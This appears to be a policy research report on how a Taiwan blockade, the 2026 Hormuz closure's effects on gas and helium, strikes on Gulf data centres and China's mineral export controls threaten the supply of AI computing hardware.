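Rhodium Group adds up a year's worth of the economic activity that would be at risk on the first day of a blockade. The largest part is $1.6 trillion in revenue at companies that use Taiwanese chips. Another $565 billion is Taiwan's other trade, and more than $270 billion is Chinese trade that would suffer as banks stopped financing shipments. The total is not an estimate of lost GDP. Revenue includes what companies pay their suppliers, so losing $1.6 trillion in revenue would mean a smaller direct loss of GDP. But Rhodium leaves out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects in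 other industries, and calls its total a minimum.

The estimates also aren't independent. Rhodium assumes that an industry's revenue at risk is proportional to the share of its chips that TSMC makes, which is the golden-screw assumption again. Bloomberg Economics used a similar method in January 2024 and estimated that a war would cost $10 trillion. Bloomberg's two editions agree, which shows that the result holds with newer trade data but doesn't test whether factories would respond to a shortage as modeled.

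### How much computing power AI would lose

A blockade or war that cut off Taiwan's chips would stop most growth in computing power, but installed accelerators would keep running, and their number would fall slowly as parts failed. A simple calculation can estimate this effect, which GDP estimates leave out.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which its *AI Chip Sales* defines as each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. Its *AI chips* gives almost the same growth for total capacity, 2.6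 times in a year. At that pace, total capacity would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

Call that stock 100. If it kept doubling every nine months, then before any failures it would be

K(t) = 100 × 2^(t/9)

after t months, which is 252 after 12 months and 635 after 24. Deliveries would therefore be 152 in the first year and 383 in the second. The calculation needs four assumptions:

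- **Growth, from Epoch AI's trend:** without a cut, deliveries follow the formula above.
- **Failures, assumed:** 5% of the accelerators in place at the start of each year stop working during it. Epoch AI gives no failure rate, only that AI hardware generally lasts several years.
- **Supply outside Taiwan, a rough estimate:** other places deliver 10% of what the whole world would have delivered without the cut.
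- **Duration, assumed:** no accelerators leave Taiwan for two years.

The 10% figure is probably too high. Taiwan supplied 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, as of January 2026, according to the economics consultancy Chmura. China's Huawei, the largest supplier with a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Its chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. TSMC also makes dies in Arizona, but they add little as long as they are sent to Taiwan for packaging.

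With the cut, the stock is 100 × 0.95 + 15.2 = 110.2 after one year and 110.2 × 0.95 + 38.3 = 143 after two. Without the cut, the same calculation gives 247 after one year and 618 after two. The table also shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| | 12 months, no cut | 12 months, cut | 24 months, no cut | 24 months, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 247 | 110 | 618 | 143 |
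| Stock would have doubled only every 12 months | 195 | 105 | 385 | 120 |
| 10% of accelerators fail each year | 242 | 105 | 601 | 133 |
| 5% of supply is outside Taiwan | 247 | 103 | 618 | 117 |
| Deliveries resume after nine months | 247 | 131 | 618 | 316 |

In the main case, a year after the cut begins, the world has 10% more computing power than at the start, but less than half of what it would have had without the cut. After two years, it has less than a quarter of what it would have had, or about as much as it would otherwise have reached in five months. These results depend more on the assumed growth rate than on the failure rate, which barely affects them. The chip industry's shortage of cleanroom space is a good reason to doubt that the stock of computing power can keep doubling every nine months.

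The duration matters most. A six-month blockade could stop deliveries for nine months, since idle fabs would take months to restart and a wafer needs about four months to become a finished accelerator. If production then resumes at the level where it stopped and grows as before, the world has only about half of its expected capacity at the end of the second year (last row), because it has lost nine months of growth as well as nine months of chips. The loss would be much smaller if TSMC managed to keep building and equipping fabs during the blockade.

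If a blockade or war stopped shipments, data centres would continue to bring new machines into service for about three months, assuming an accelerator takes that long to install. That is roughly their time to survive. Epoch AI uses the same installation time to estimate that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The time to survive may be shorter now, because the cloud company CoreWeave had cut its installation time from three months to weeks by late 2025.

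Larger stockpiles of chips are hard to build. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) argues that companies can't store or substitute chips as easily as oil, because a new source often means redesigning and recertifying software. Stockpiling accelerators also leaves scarce machines idle while newer ones overtake them. In a RAND exercise described in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, American officials and companies that depend on chips generally found no good short-term options.

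Measuring computing power by arithmetic speed alone probably understates the loss. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, also need fast memory and fast links between chips, and both have improved quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. If that growth would otherwise have continued, a year's cut in supply would leave the world with about 29% of its expected capacity for agents, compared with 45% of its expected capacity measured by arithmetic speed.

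The leading AI companies could expand their computing power more than the world as a whole could. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they could keep growing for a time by outbidding other users, provided that a market crash hadn't taken away their funding. Even with Taiwan's fabs working normally, renting an accelerator cost about 30% more in May 2026 than at the start of the year. Old chips would also stay useful for longer. By Epoch AI's count, developers have typically published the last frontier model trained on a leading chip about four years after the chip's release.

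If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, recovery would take years. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three years to go from the start of construction to volume production, even with help from Taiwanese engineers and suppliers. After a war, Taiwan might have little help to send, and every chipmaker in the world would be ordering the same machines from ASML.

### Does dependence on its chips protect Taiwan?

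Taiwan's leaders have sometimes argued that the island's chips are a "silicon shield". Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, summarises this as the claim that China won't attack because it needs the chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

The case for deterrence rests on what China would lose. Chinese chipmakers could produce only about 6% of what the country's consumer-electronics industry needed in 2022, and TSMC supplied 70% of the rest, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022). A blockade would close Chinese factories within weeks. Bloomberg estimates that it would cost China almost three times as large a share of GDP as it would cost the United States. Epoch AI, using a different model, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip-supply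 shocks as the United States.

An attack would be expensive by these estimates, but the expense would not necessarily decide whether China attacks. Rhodium Group and the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, commissioned studies of what a failed invasion would do to China. In the scenario, China lost some 100,000 military personnel. The studies found that the harm to China would be very great, but warned against assuming that this would deter Xi, since he might think inaction even more dangerous to him, for example if Taiwan seemed about to separate permanently. China's leaders also wanted the island long before it made chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* adds that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies using foreign foundries for their advanced chips, which would be odd if Beijing's aim were to gain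 TSMC's capacity.

Taiwan's silicon shield is weakest in AI, because American export controls already deny China most of the best accelerators. China therefore has less AI supply to lose from a war than the United States does. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that this could make an attack attractive to China as a way to end America's lead. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) shows that influential Chinese writers see the fabs as worth capturing. The economist Chen Wenling, for example, called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC. China would find it very difficult to keep captured fabs running, because they need machines, parts and software that other countries could withhold. But it could deprive the United States of accelerators just by stopping production at the fabs.

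The claim that chips secure American protection is harder to test. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that the shield is a myth because Washington has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, decades before the island became a major chipmaker. But President Truman ruled out military aid to Taiwan in January 1950 and sent the navy only after the Korean War began that June. Even if the United States had an older motive for protecting Taiwan, chips may add to it.

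Recent American statements don't follow the shield theory closely. At a 2025 security conference in Singapore, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "fight and win" if deterrence failed. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) reports that he didn't mention the island on stage a year later, when American AI companies depended on it at least as much. One speech is weak evidence, especially soon after a summit between Trump and Xi, and American governments have usually been deliberately vague about whether they would fight.

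Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that Taiwan's chip industry could draw the United States into a war over the island. TSMC is investing about $250 billion in American plants, which he says may come to look like "a large bribe" to make the United States defend Taiwan. In his view, protecting chip factories can't justify a war with a nuclear power so close to its own territory. This is an argument against US intervention, and it doesn't refute the prediction that the United States would feel compelled to intervene.

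Many Taiwanese worry that Washington will lose interest in the island once the United States can make its own chips. In September 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick proposed moving half of chip production to the United States, and Taiwan's vice-premier Cheng Li-chiun refused. Asia Times attributes the refusal to the belief that the world's reliance on Taiwanese chips helps to prevent an attack. The Trump administration aims to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips with domestic production by the end of its term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

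Whether Goldstein or the Taiwanese critics are right depends on what the American plants can do alone. While the plants rely on Taiwan for packaging, engineers and new processes, they give American companies another reason to care about the island. A complete American supply chain would remove much of that reason and weaken America's economic motive to defend Taiwan. But it would also help the United States endure a long crisis and make it harder for China to coerce Washington by threatening the supply of chips. RAND suggests that such an advantage could itself help to deter an attack.

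The silicon shield offers little protection against a quarantine, because it depends on China and the United States both expecting an attack to cut off the supply of chips. If Chinese coast guard ships inspected tankers but let cargo planes carrying chips leave, Taiwan could lose control of its ports while accelerators continued to arrive in Texas.

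## The 2026 Hormuz closure: a test of chipmakers' gas and helium supplies

East Asia's fabs rely on imported fuel and gases, and in 2026 a war in the Persian Gulf cut off part of both. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran, which retaliated by largely closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Until then, about a fifth of the world's oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) passed through the strait.

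### Ras Laffan and the strait

Qatar supplied nearly a fifth of the world's LNG in 2025, most of it from a single complex at Ras Laffan. On 2 March, after Iranian attacks, the state company QatarEnergy stopped making LNG and "associated products" (S&P Global, *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks*, 2026). Missiles then damaged two of the complex's 14 liquefaction units. This removed about 17% of Qatar's export capacity, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026). QatarEnergy's chief executive said helium output would fall by 14% (Gas Processing News, *QatarEnergy CEO*, 2026).

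The closure of the strait threatened all of Qatar's exports but could end within weeks of a peace agreement. The damage to the plant affects about a sixth of those exports and will last for years whatever happens in the war.

In early December, the strait is still mostly closed. Visible traffic fell to 6% of the pre-war average of about 138 ships a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Actual traffic is higher, because many ships now switch off the transponders that broadcast their position. Qatar's LNG exports had almost stopped by late August, after a projectile attack on a tanker. gCaptain's *Qatar Rewrites Its Gas Playbook With Old Tankers and New Tactics* (2026) describes how QatarEnergy restarted them. In September, the company sent a 29-year-old tanker through the strait with its lights and transponder off, and a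 newer ship picked up the cargo off Oman and took it to China.

By early November, 13 to 15 LNG cargoes were leaving Ras Laffan every ten days, about half the pre-war rate, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). European gas still cost more than twice as much as before the war.

### Why chipmakers need helium

Helium conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing. Etching machines feed it into the narrow gap between the wafer and its holder to cool the wafer, because the near-vacuum around the wafer carries away very little heat. Engineers also use helium to find leaks in vacuum equipment. They spray it around the joints and check for it inside with a detector, because its tiny atoms get through gaps that would stop most other gases. Moses Chan, a physicist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to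 helium?* (2026), said neon could replace helium in cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much.

Radioactive decay in underground rock produces helium, some of which collects in natural gas deposits. It is usually too dilute to be worth drilling for on its own. An LNG plant makes it easier to recover, because helium has the lowest boiling point of any gas and remains a gas when the methane turns to liquid. But helium recovered this way depends on LNG production. When Qatar stopped making LNG, it also stopped making helium, and it could not restart a gas plant under missile attack to take advantage of high helium prices.

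Helium is also hard to store. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about −269°C in insulated containers, but heat leaks in, and after only about six weeks the containers must vent gas. Compressed helium keeps for longer but takes up several times as much space, and very large stores need suitable caverns or rock formations. The United States had such a store in Texas. Congress ordered its privatisation in 2013, and the government completed the sale in 2024, two years before the war (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

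### How exposed were Taiwan and South Korea?

*Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a memo published in April by the French think tank IFRI, gives the best account of Taiwan's position. LNG generated nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and Qatar supplied about a third of the LNG, so Qatari gas produced roughly 16% of the island's power. Taiwan relied on Qatar far more for helium, getting 86% of its imports from there. By country of origin, Taiwan's helium imports score about 7,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, compared with roughly 2,500 for its LNG.

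This dependence was fairly new. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, which are nearly all helium, at 46% four years earlier. That may explain why *Strait of Hormuz Closure* (2026), by the American energy-research foundation EPRINC, gives only "up to 50%" for Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers. That figure is too low for Taiwan in 2025, though it may be about right for South Korea.

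South Korea also generates nearly a third of its electricity from gas, as TechInsights' *Why the Strait of Hormuz is a Semiconductor Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2026) notes. SK Hynix, the country's largest HBM maker, told Reuters in March that it had several sources of helium and enough stock, and that there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it. The company did not say how many weeks the stock would last.

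Other forecasts were much gloomier. Tom's Hardware's *The ongoing Strait of Hormuz blockage*, written early in the war, warned that a helium shortage lasting more than two weeks could cause chipmakers serious problems. In mid-March, Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Taiwan would struggle to get enough LNG and helium unless the war ended quickly.

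### Gas: enough supply, at a high price

The war did not end quickly, but Taiwan found replacement gas. CPC, the state company that imports all of Taiwan's LNG, obtained cargoes from the United States and Australia, including some bound for Japan and South Korea. Simorre reports that both countries apparently agreed to the diversions, partly because they wanted Taiwanese chip production to continue. By 9 March, Taiwan's government had arranged 20 cargoes and said supplies were safe through April.

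Taiwan had more time to do this than its small gas stocks suggest. In most of CSIS's blockade wargames, the island received no imports and ran out of gas within ten days. But if only Qatar's third of the supply is missing, a stock that covers ten days of full consumption lasts about thirty. Tankers that had already left the Gulf when the war began would have added about two more weeks.

The government expected CPC to spend an extra $6.5 billion on gas and oil by June or July. The price of gas for power stations rose by about 42% in April, and the state electricity company, Taipower, estimated that this would cost it $315 million a month for the rest of the year. With local elections due in November, the government decided not to raise electricity prices, and it proposed an $11 billion recapitalisation of CPC over four years. Taiwan's taxpayers are therefore covering much of the increase in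 the fabs' energy costs. Simorre warns that this leaves CPC and Taipower with less money to invest in storage and the grid, which Taiwan would need in a longer crisis.

In May, TechInsights warned that fuel shortages could make Asian power supplies unstable. Even a brief power interruption can ruin wafers in a fab. There is little sign of such disruption at TSMC, whose N3 lines were running at full capacity in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint.

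### Helium: the largest buyers coped best

Helium was harder to replace because several countries restricted exports. Russia imposed temporary controls in April. China announced a temporary export ban on 10 July, two days after a three-month ceasefire in the Iran war collapsed. In *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, Hsiao (2026) interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. Russia, China and Qatar had together supplied 95% of Taiwan's helium in 2025.

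Most of the replacement helium came from the United States, the world's largest producer. By July, it had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Canada also supplied some, and the French company Air Liquide, one of TSMC's main suppliers, planned to draw on its underground stores in Europe.

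Helium prices nearly doubled in some cases. In Japan, the gas company Nippon Sanso raised its prices by just over 30% from July (Chiang (2026), in *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). Helium is such a small part of the cost of an AI accelerator that even a doubling matters little to chipmakers, so they could outbid most other users. EPRINC estimates that chips, flat-panel displays and fibre-optic cables together account for 17% of world helium demand and that Qatar provided 35% of supply. Without Qatar, the remaining supply was still nearly four times what those industries needed, though contracts and export restrictions prevented some of it from being redirected.

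Recycling reduced the amount of helium that the largest companies had to buy. TSMC expanded its recycling after an earlier shortage in 2021, and Simorre gives recovery rates of up to 80 to 90%. Suppose a fab uses 100 units of helium a month and has 60 in stock. Without recycling, the stock lasts 18 days. If the fab recovers 80% of what it uses, it needs only 20 new units a month and the stock lasts three months. At 90%, it lasts six months. These are best-case rates. Recycling also doesn't diversify the sources of the helium a company still buys, though it makes the quantity small enough to find elsewhere.

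TSMC told Simorre in April that it had seen "no significant impact at this stage". The Taiwanese branch of SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association, said that fabs had avoided shutdowns. Later evidence supports these statements, although both organizations have reasons to reassure customers. TSMC filled its N3 lines in the third quarter, which would have been very difficult if it had been short of helium. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. The helium shortage has therefore probably not noticeably reduced the supply of AI accelerators.

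Smaller chipmakers fared worse. Many make older, cheaper chips and have no recycling equipment, so they need more new helium for each dollar of sales. Liu Pei-Chen, an economist at a Taiwanese research institute, told Simorre in April that these companies were already facing longer delivery times and, in some cases, lower profits. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor has said that one of its three helium suppliers is rationing deliveries.

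Some people in the industry also told Simorre that if the disruption lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter, manufacturers might favour their most profitable customers and leave carmakers and consumer-electronics firms short of chips. The disruption has now lasted that long, and consumer-electronics firms are short of memory. But AI's demand for memory is enough to explain that shortage, so the shortage is not good evidence that the prediction about helium came true.

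Helium supply has not returned to normal. LNG tanker numbers are a poor guide to helium shipments because helium travels in its own containers. In late October, St. John described Qatar's helium exports as still "severely curtailed", and the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which will make more federal finance available to producers.

### What Taiwan is changing

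Taiwan plans to buy less gas from the Middle East and to raise the American share of its LNG from about 10% to 15–20% by 2029. CPC had already signed a contract for 1.2 million tonnes a year through 2050. American gas doesn't pass through Hormuz, but it still arrives by sea, so it wouldn't help in a blockade of Taiwan.

Nuclear power would help in both cases, because a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel inside it. Taiwan closed its last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, in May 2025. On 27 March, Taipower applied to renew the plant's licence, and President William Lai cited AI's demand for electricity as one reason to restart nuclear power. Industry sources told Simorre that a restart would take from several months to a year and a half. The economics ministry had already found restarts at two plants feasible in December 2025, before the war, but the war made the policy easier for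 Lai's traditionally anti-nuclear party to defend. In the meantime, the government has asked for more output from a coal-fired plant.

Wu Chih-yi of the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association has proposed a strategic helium reserve like the ones countries keep for oil. It would be more expensive to maintain than an oil reserve because helium is harder to store, but the largest fabs recycle helium, so a modest amount would last them a long time. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warns that chipmakers are replacing their dependence on Qatar with dependence on the United States, a new risk that a reserve would also reduce.

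### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The war also damaged data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company, and a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain. *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (w.media, 2026) reproduces an AWS statement describing structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. At the time of that report, at least 25 services were down and 34 more were running poorly. Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March.

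Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this backup failed in the Emirates because the strikes knocked out two of the three zones at once. The system relies on accidents rarely happening in two places on the same day, but an enemy can choose several targets.

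On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach.

These were general cloud sites, much smaller than the AI campuses that Gulf states plan to build, and their loss made little difference to the world's computing power. But more than six months after the drones hit, AWS was still replacing the damaged equipment and could not say when full service would return. A strike on a large AI campus would destroy accelerators already in use, which a blockade of Taiwan would not do, and the owner would have to wait in line for replacements.

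## Critical minerals and China's export controls

China refines most of the world's supply of several metals, so it can cause a shortage just by publishing a notice that restricts exports. It has restricted exports repeatedly since 2023. The 2026 helium shortage, by contrast, happened because missiles hit a gas plant and a war closed a strait. AI infrastructure needs only small amounts of the metals China controls, but some of its parts work poorly or not at all without them.

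### Where the minerals go

Gallium nitride transistors switch current faster than silicon ones and waste less of it as heat, so designers increasingly use them in the power supplies of AI servers. Gallium arsenide goes into lasers, including many of those that send data over short optical links. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS), puts American industry's total gallium consumption in 2025 at 19 tonnes. Silicon or silicon carbide can replace gallium nitride in a power supply, but makes it less efficient or larger. A gallium shortage would therefore make new data centres less efficient, but would be unlikely to stop their construction.

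Germanium keeps light inside optical fibres. Manufacturers add germanium dioxide to the fibre's glass core so that the core refracts more strongly than the surrounding glass and reflects light back inwards. AI data centres need a lot of fibre because thousands of accelerators constantly exchange data. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) lists fibre optics as the metal's largest use in the United States.

The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, a light rare earth. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer heavy rare earths, keeps them magnetic when they get hot. Manufacturers use these magnets in hard drives, in cooling fans and pumps, and in the motors that position wafers inside chipmaking machines.

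Yttrium, which the industry counts as a heavy rare earth, protects gas turbine blades. The gas in an advanced turbine is hot enough to melt the blades, so air flowing through them cools them from inside and a thin ceramic coating of zirconia shields them from outside. A coating of pure zirconia would crack because its crystal structure changes as it heats and cools. Adding yttrium oxide prevents this. Calcium or magnesium oxide can also stabilize zirconia, but Johnston (2026) notes in *Yttrium* that the resulting ceramics are generally less tough.

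Chipmakers also use yttrium coatings. The plasma in an etching machine erodes the machine's own parts as well as the wafer, and particles that flake off can ruin chips. Equipment makers coat vulnerable parts with yttrium oxide to reduce this contamination (王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*).

An accelerator already in a data centre needs no more gallium, but a turbine's blade coatings wear out, and engineers need yttrium to replace them during overhauls. A long yttrium shortage could therefore eventually affect power plants that are already running, as well as delay new ones.

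### Why refining is the chokepoint

Gallium is mainly a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. When a refinery dissolves the ore in caustic soda, the gallium dissolves too, and the refinery can extract it from the liquid if it has the equipment. At that concentration, about 380,000 tonnes of bauxite, a tiny fraction of what the world mines each year, contain as much gallium as the United States used in 2025 (19 tonnes).

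Few companies outside China have installed the equipment, because the market is so small. At the average American import price of $580 a kilogram, the world's 2025 output of 900 tonnes would have been worth about $520 million. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016. By Schnebele's figures, China now accounts for 99% of output, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index by country of about 9,800, close to the maximum of 10,000.

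Germanium comes mostly from zinc ores and partly from coal. A refinery in Canada recovers germanium from zinc concentrate produced at a mine in Alaska. Tolcin names China as the leading producer but doesn't give its share of world production, because most companies don't publish their output. Because germanium is a by-product, its supply responds weakly to its price. A zinc company won't smelt more zinc just because germanium has become expensive, though it may install equipment to recover more germanium from the ore it already handles.

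Rare earths are hard to refine because they are so alike. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes it with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour, then repeats the step many times. Suppose each stage multiplies the ratio of the wanted element to its neighbour by 1.5. Starting from equal amounts, the ratio after n stages is

R = 1.5ⁿ

High-purity yttrium oxide is 99.999% pure, a ratio of about 100,000 to 1. With a separation factor of 1.5 per stage, reaching that purity takes n = ln 100,000 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 28 stages. This figure assumes a single pair of elements and ideal conditions. Real plants separate many elements at once and use hundreds of stages, which a new operator has to learn to keep in balance.

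China's share of the rare-earth magnet supply chain rises at each step from the mine to the finished magnet. According to the IEA, in 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the strongest type of magnet. In 2005, it made about half of those magnets. The IEA also counts China as the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of 70%.

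The supply of heavy rare earths also depends on the type of ore. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* ranks the United States as the second-largest miner of rare earths, with 51,000 tonnes in 2025. But yttrium, a heavy rare earth, makes up only about 0.12% of the rare earths at Mountain Pass, the country's main mine. Even if the entire 51,000 tonnes had come from there, it would have contained about 60 tonnes of yttrium, a fifth of American consumption. The richest deposits of heavy rare earths are in southern China and Myanmar, and Myanmar's ore goes to China for processing. The consultancy CRU, cited by 王, estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity for separating heavy rare earths.

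### From licences to rules on foreign goods

In August 2023, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. The same year, it banned exports of technology for processing rare earths, which makes it harder for other countries to build refineries.

In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls on China, Beijing banned exports to American military users of all "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The same notice also banned, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to any American buyer, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. Antimony goes into flame retardants and into the lead-acid batteries that many data centres use for backup power.

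In April 2025, China retaliated against American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rules apply to buyers everywhere.

The October 2025 rules were much broader. They added five more rare earths, along with refining equipment, battery materials and graphite products. They also covered goods made outside China for the first time. Under the commerce ministry's notice 61, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export listed goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The United States has long applied similar rules to foreign products made with American chip technology.

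Notice 61 also required case-by-case review of exports for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and the machines and materials used to produce them. The logic-chip category includes every leading AI accelerator. The memory threshold applies to the flash chips in storage drives but not to HBM, which has far fewer layers. Exports for AI research with potential military uses would have needed the same review.

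The IEA estimates that fully enforcing the October rules would put at risk $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China. Like Rhodium Group's total for Taiwan, this figure is the value of goods that depend on the supply, not a forecast of lost GDP.

After Trump and Xi reached a truce, China suspended the October rules for a year, before the provisions on foreign-made goods took effect. It then suspended the clause banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but China extended each by two months. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists the six notices covered by the first extension. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the dates of the second.

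| Introduced | Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but dual-use exports to US military users remain banned |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, all destinations | In force |
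| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, technology, battery materials and foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Tighter limits on dual-use exports to Japan | In force |

China imposed the restrictions on Japan during a dispute over Taiwan. The truce with Washington does not cover them.

The truce eased China's export controls less than American officials had said it would. Johnston records that in November 2025 the United States said China would issue general licences that would in effect end the April controls. China began issuing these licences, but only to selected exporters. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) described the April system as still in force on 1 December.

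A Chinese trade researcher told the state newspaper Global Times that the latest extension showed goodwill (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The extension also gives buyers very little time to plan. A company that orders gallium in December can't be sure that a delivery in February will be legal.

### What a licence application reveals

The Chinese exporter applies to the commerce ministry for a licence, naming the end user and the material's intended use. Much of the information in the application has to come from the foreign customer. Officials can approve the shipment, refuse it, ask more questions or leave the application pending. An ordinary licence covers a particular sale, while a general licence lets an exporter ship repeatedly without reapplying.

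Together, licence applications show officials which companies depend on a material, how much they use and in which products. The licensing system thus combines what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon and chokepoint effects, because the office that can stop a shipment also learns whom that would hurt. One trader told the price-reporting agency Argus that large companies willing to share this information would probably get licences fairly smoothly, but that many were not willing. A chip-equipment maker could expose a trade secret by sharing the details, and a defence contractor may not be free to disclose them.

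Many American chipmakers had bought scandium, which has small uses in chip processing and packaging, from suppliers in third countries. China requires export license applicants to declare the end user even for those purchases, according to an American official quoted in a Reuters report carried by StratNews Global.

Licensing also makes it harder to prepare for a cut in supply. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) reports that the 2023 rules required a committed end use for every shipment, which made it difficult to rebuild stocks outside China. Buyers that can import only what they are about to use can't build up reserves to keep operating longer after a cut.

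Money also helps less than it did with helium, which chipmakers secured by outbidding other users. A rich buyer can outbid others for yttrium already outside China but can't buy an export licence. 王 adds that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence because they fear the material will reach a forbidden user.

### Prices, shipments and stopped production

The clearest effect is the gap between prices inside and outside China. The table shows prices outside China as multiples of the Chinese price. The April figures are the IEA's for Europe, and the November figures are Bloomberg's, as cited by 王.

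| | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | about 5 | 12 |
| Germanium | almost 3 | not given |
| Terbium | about 5 | about 8 |
| Dysprosium | about 5 | about 20 |
| Yttrium oxide | not given | about 125 |

The gaps widened while the October rules and the American ban were both suspended, so the remaining licensing systems were evidently enough to keep these metals scarce.

Yttrium's price rose the most. In Europe, it was about $6 a kilogram in January 2025, $270 that November and about $1,150 in November 2026. In North America, it reached $1,650 that same month, according to figures from the investment firm Sprott in *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Very little yttrium is sold at these prices. The head of the mining company Aclara thinks the yttrium on sale outside China probably left the country before the controls.

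China's yttrium shipments to the United States nearly stopped after export controls began in April 2025. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports 17 tons in the eight months after the controls began, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before. About 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide arrived in March 2026, but none in May or June. Exports rose again in July, according to *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026).

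Other countries fared better until China's dispute with Japan. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Yttrium Exports Remained Depressed in Q2 2026* (2026) shows that China's total yttrium exports had almost returned to normal by the end of 2025, then fell sharply after China tightened its rules for Japan, the largest customer.

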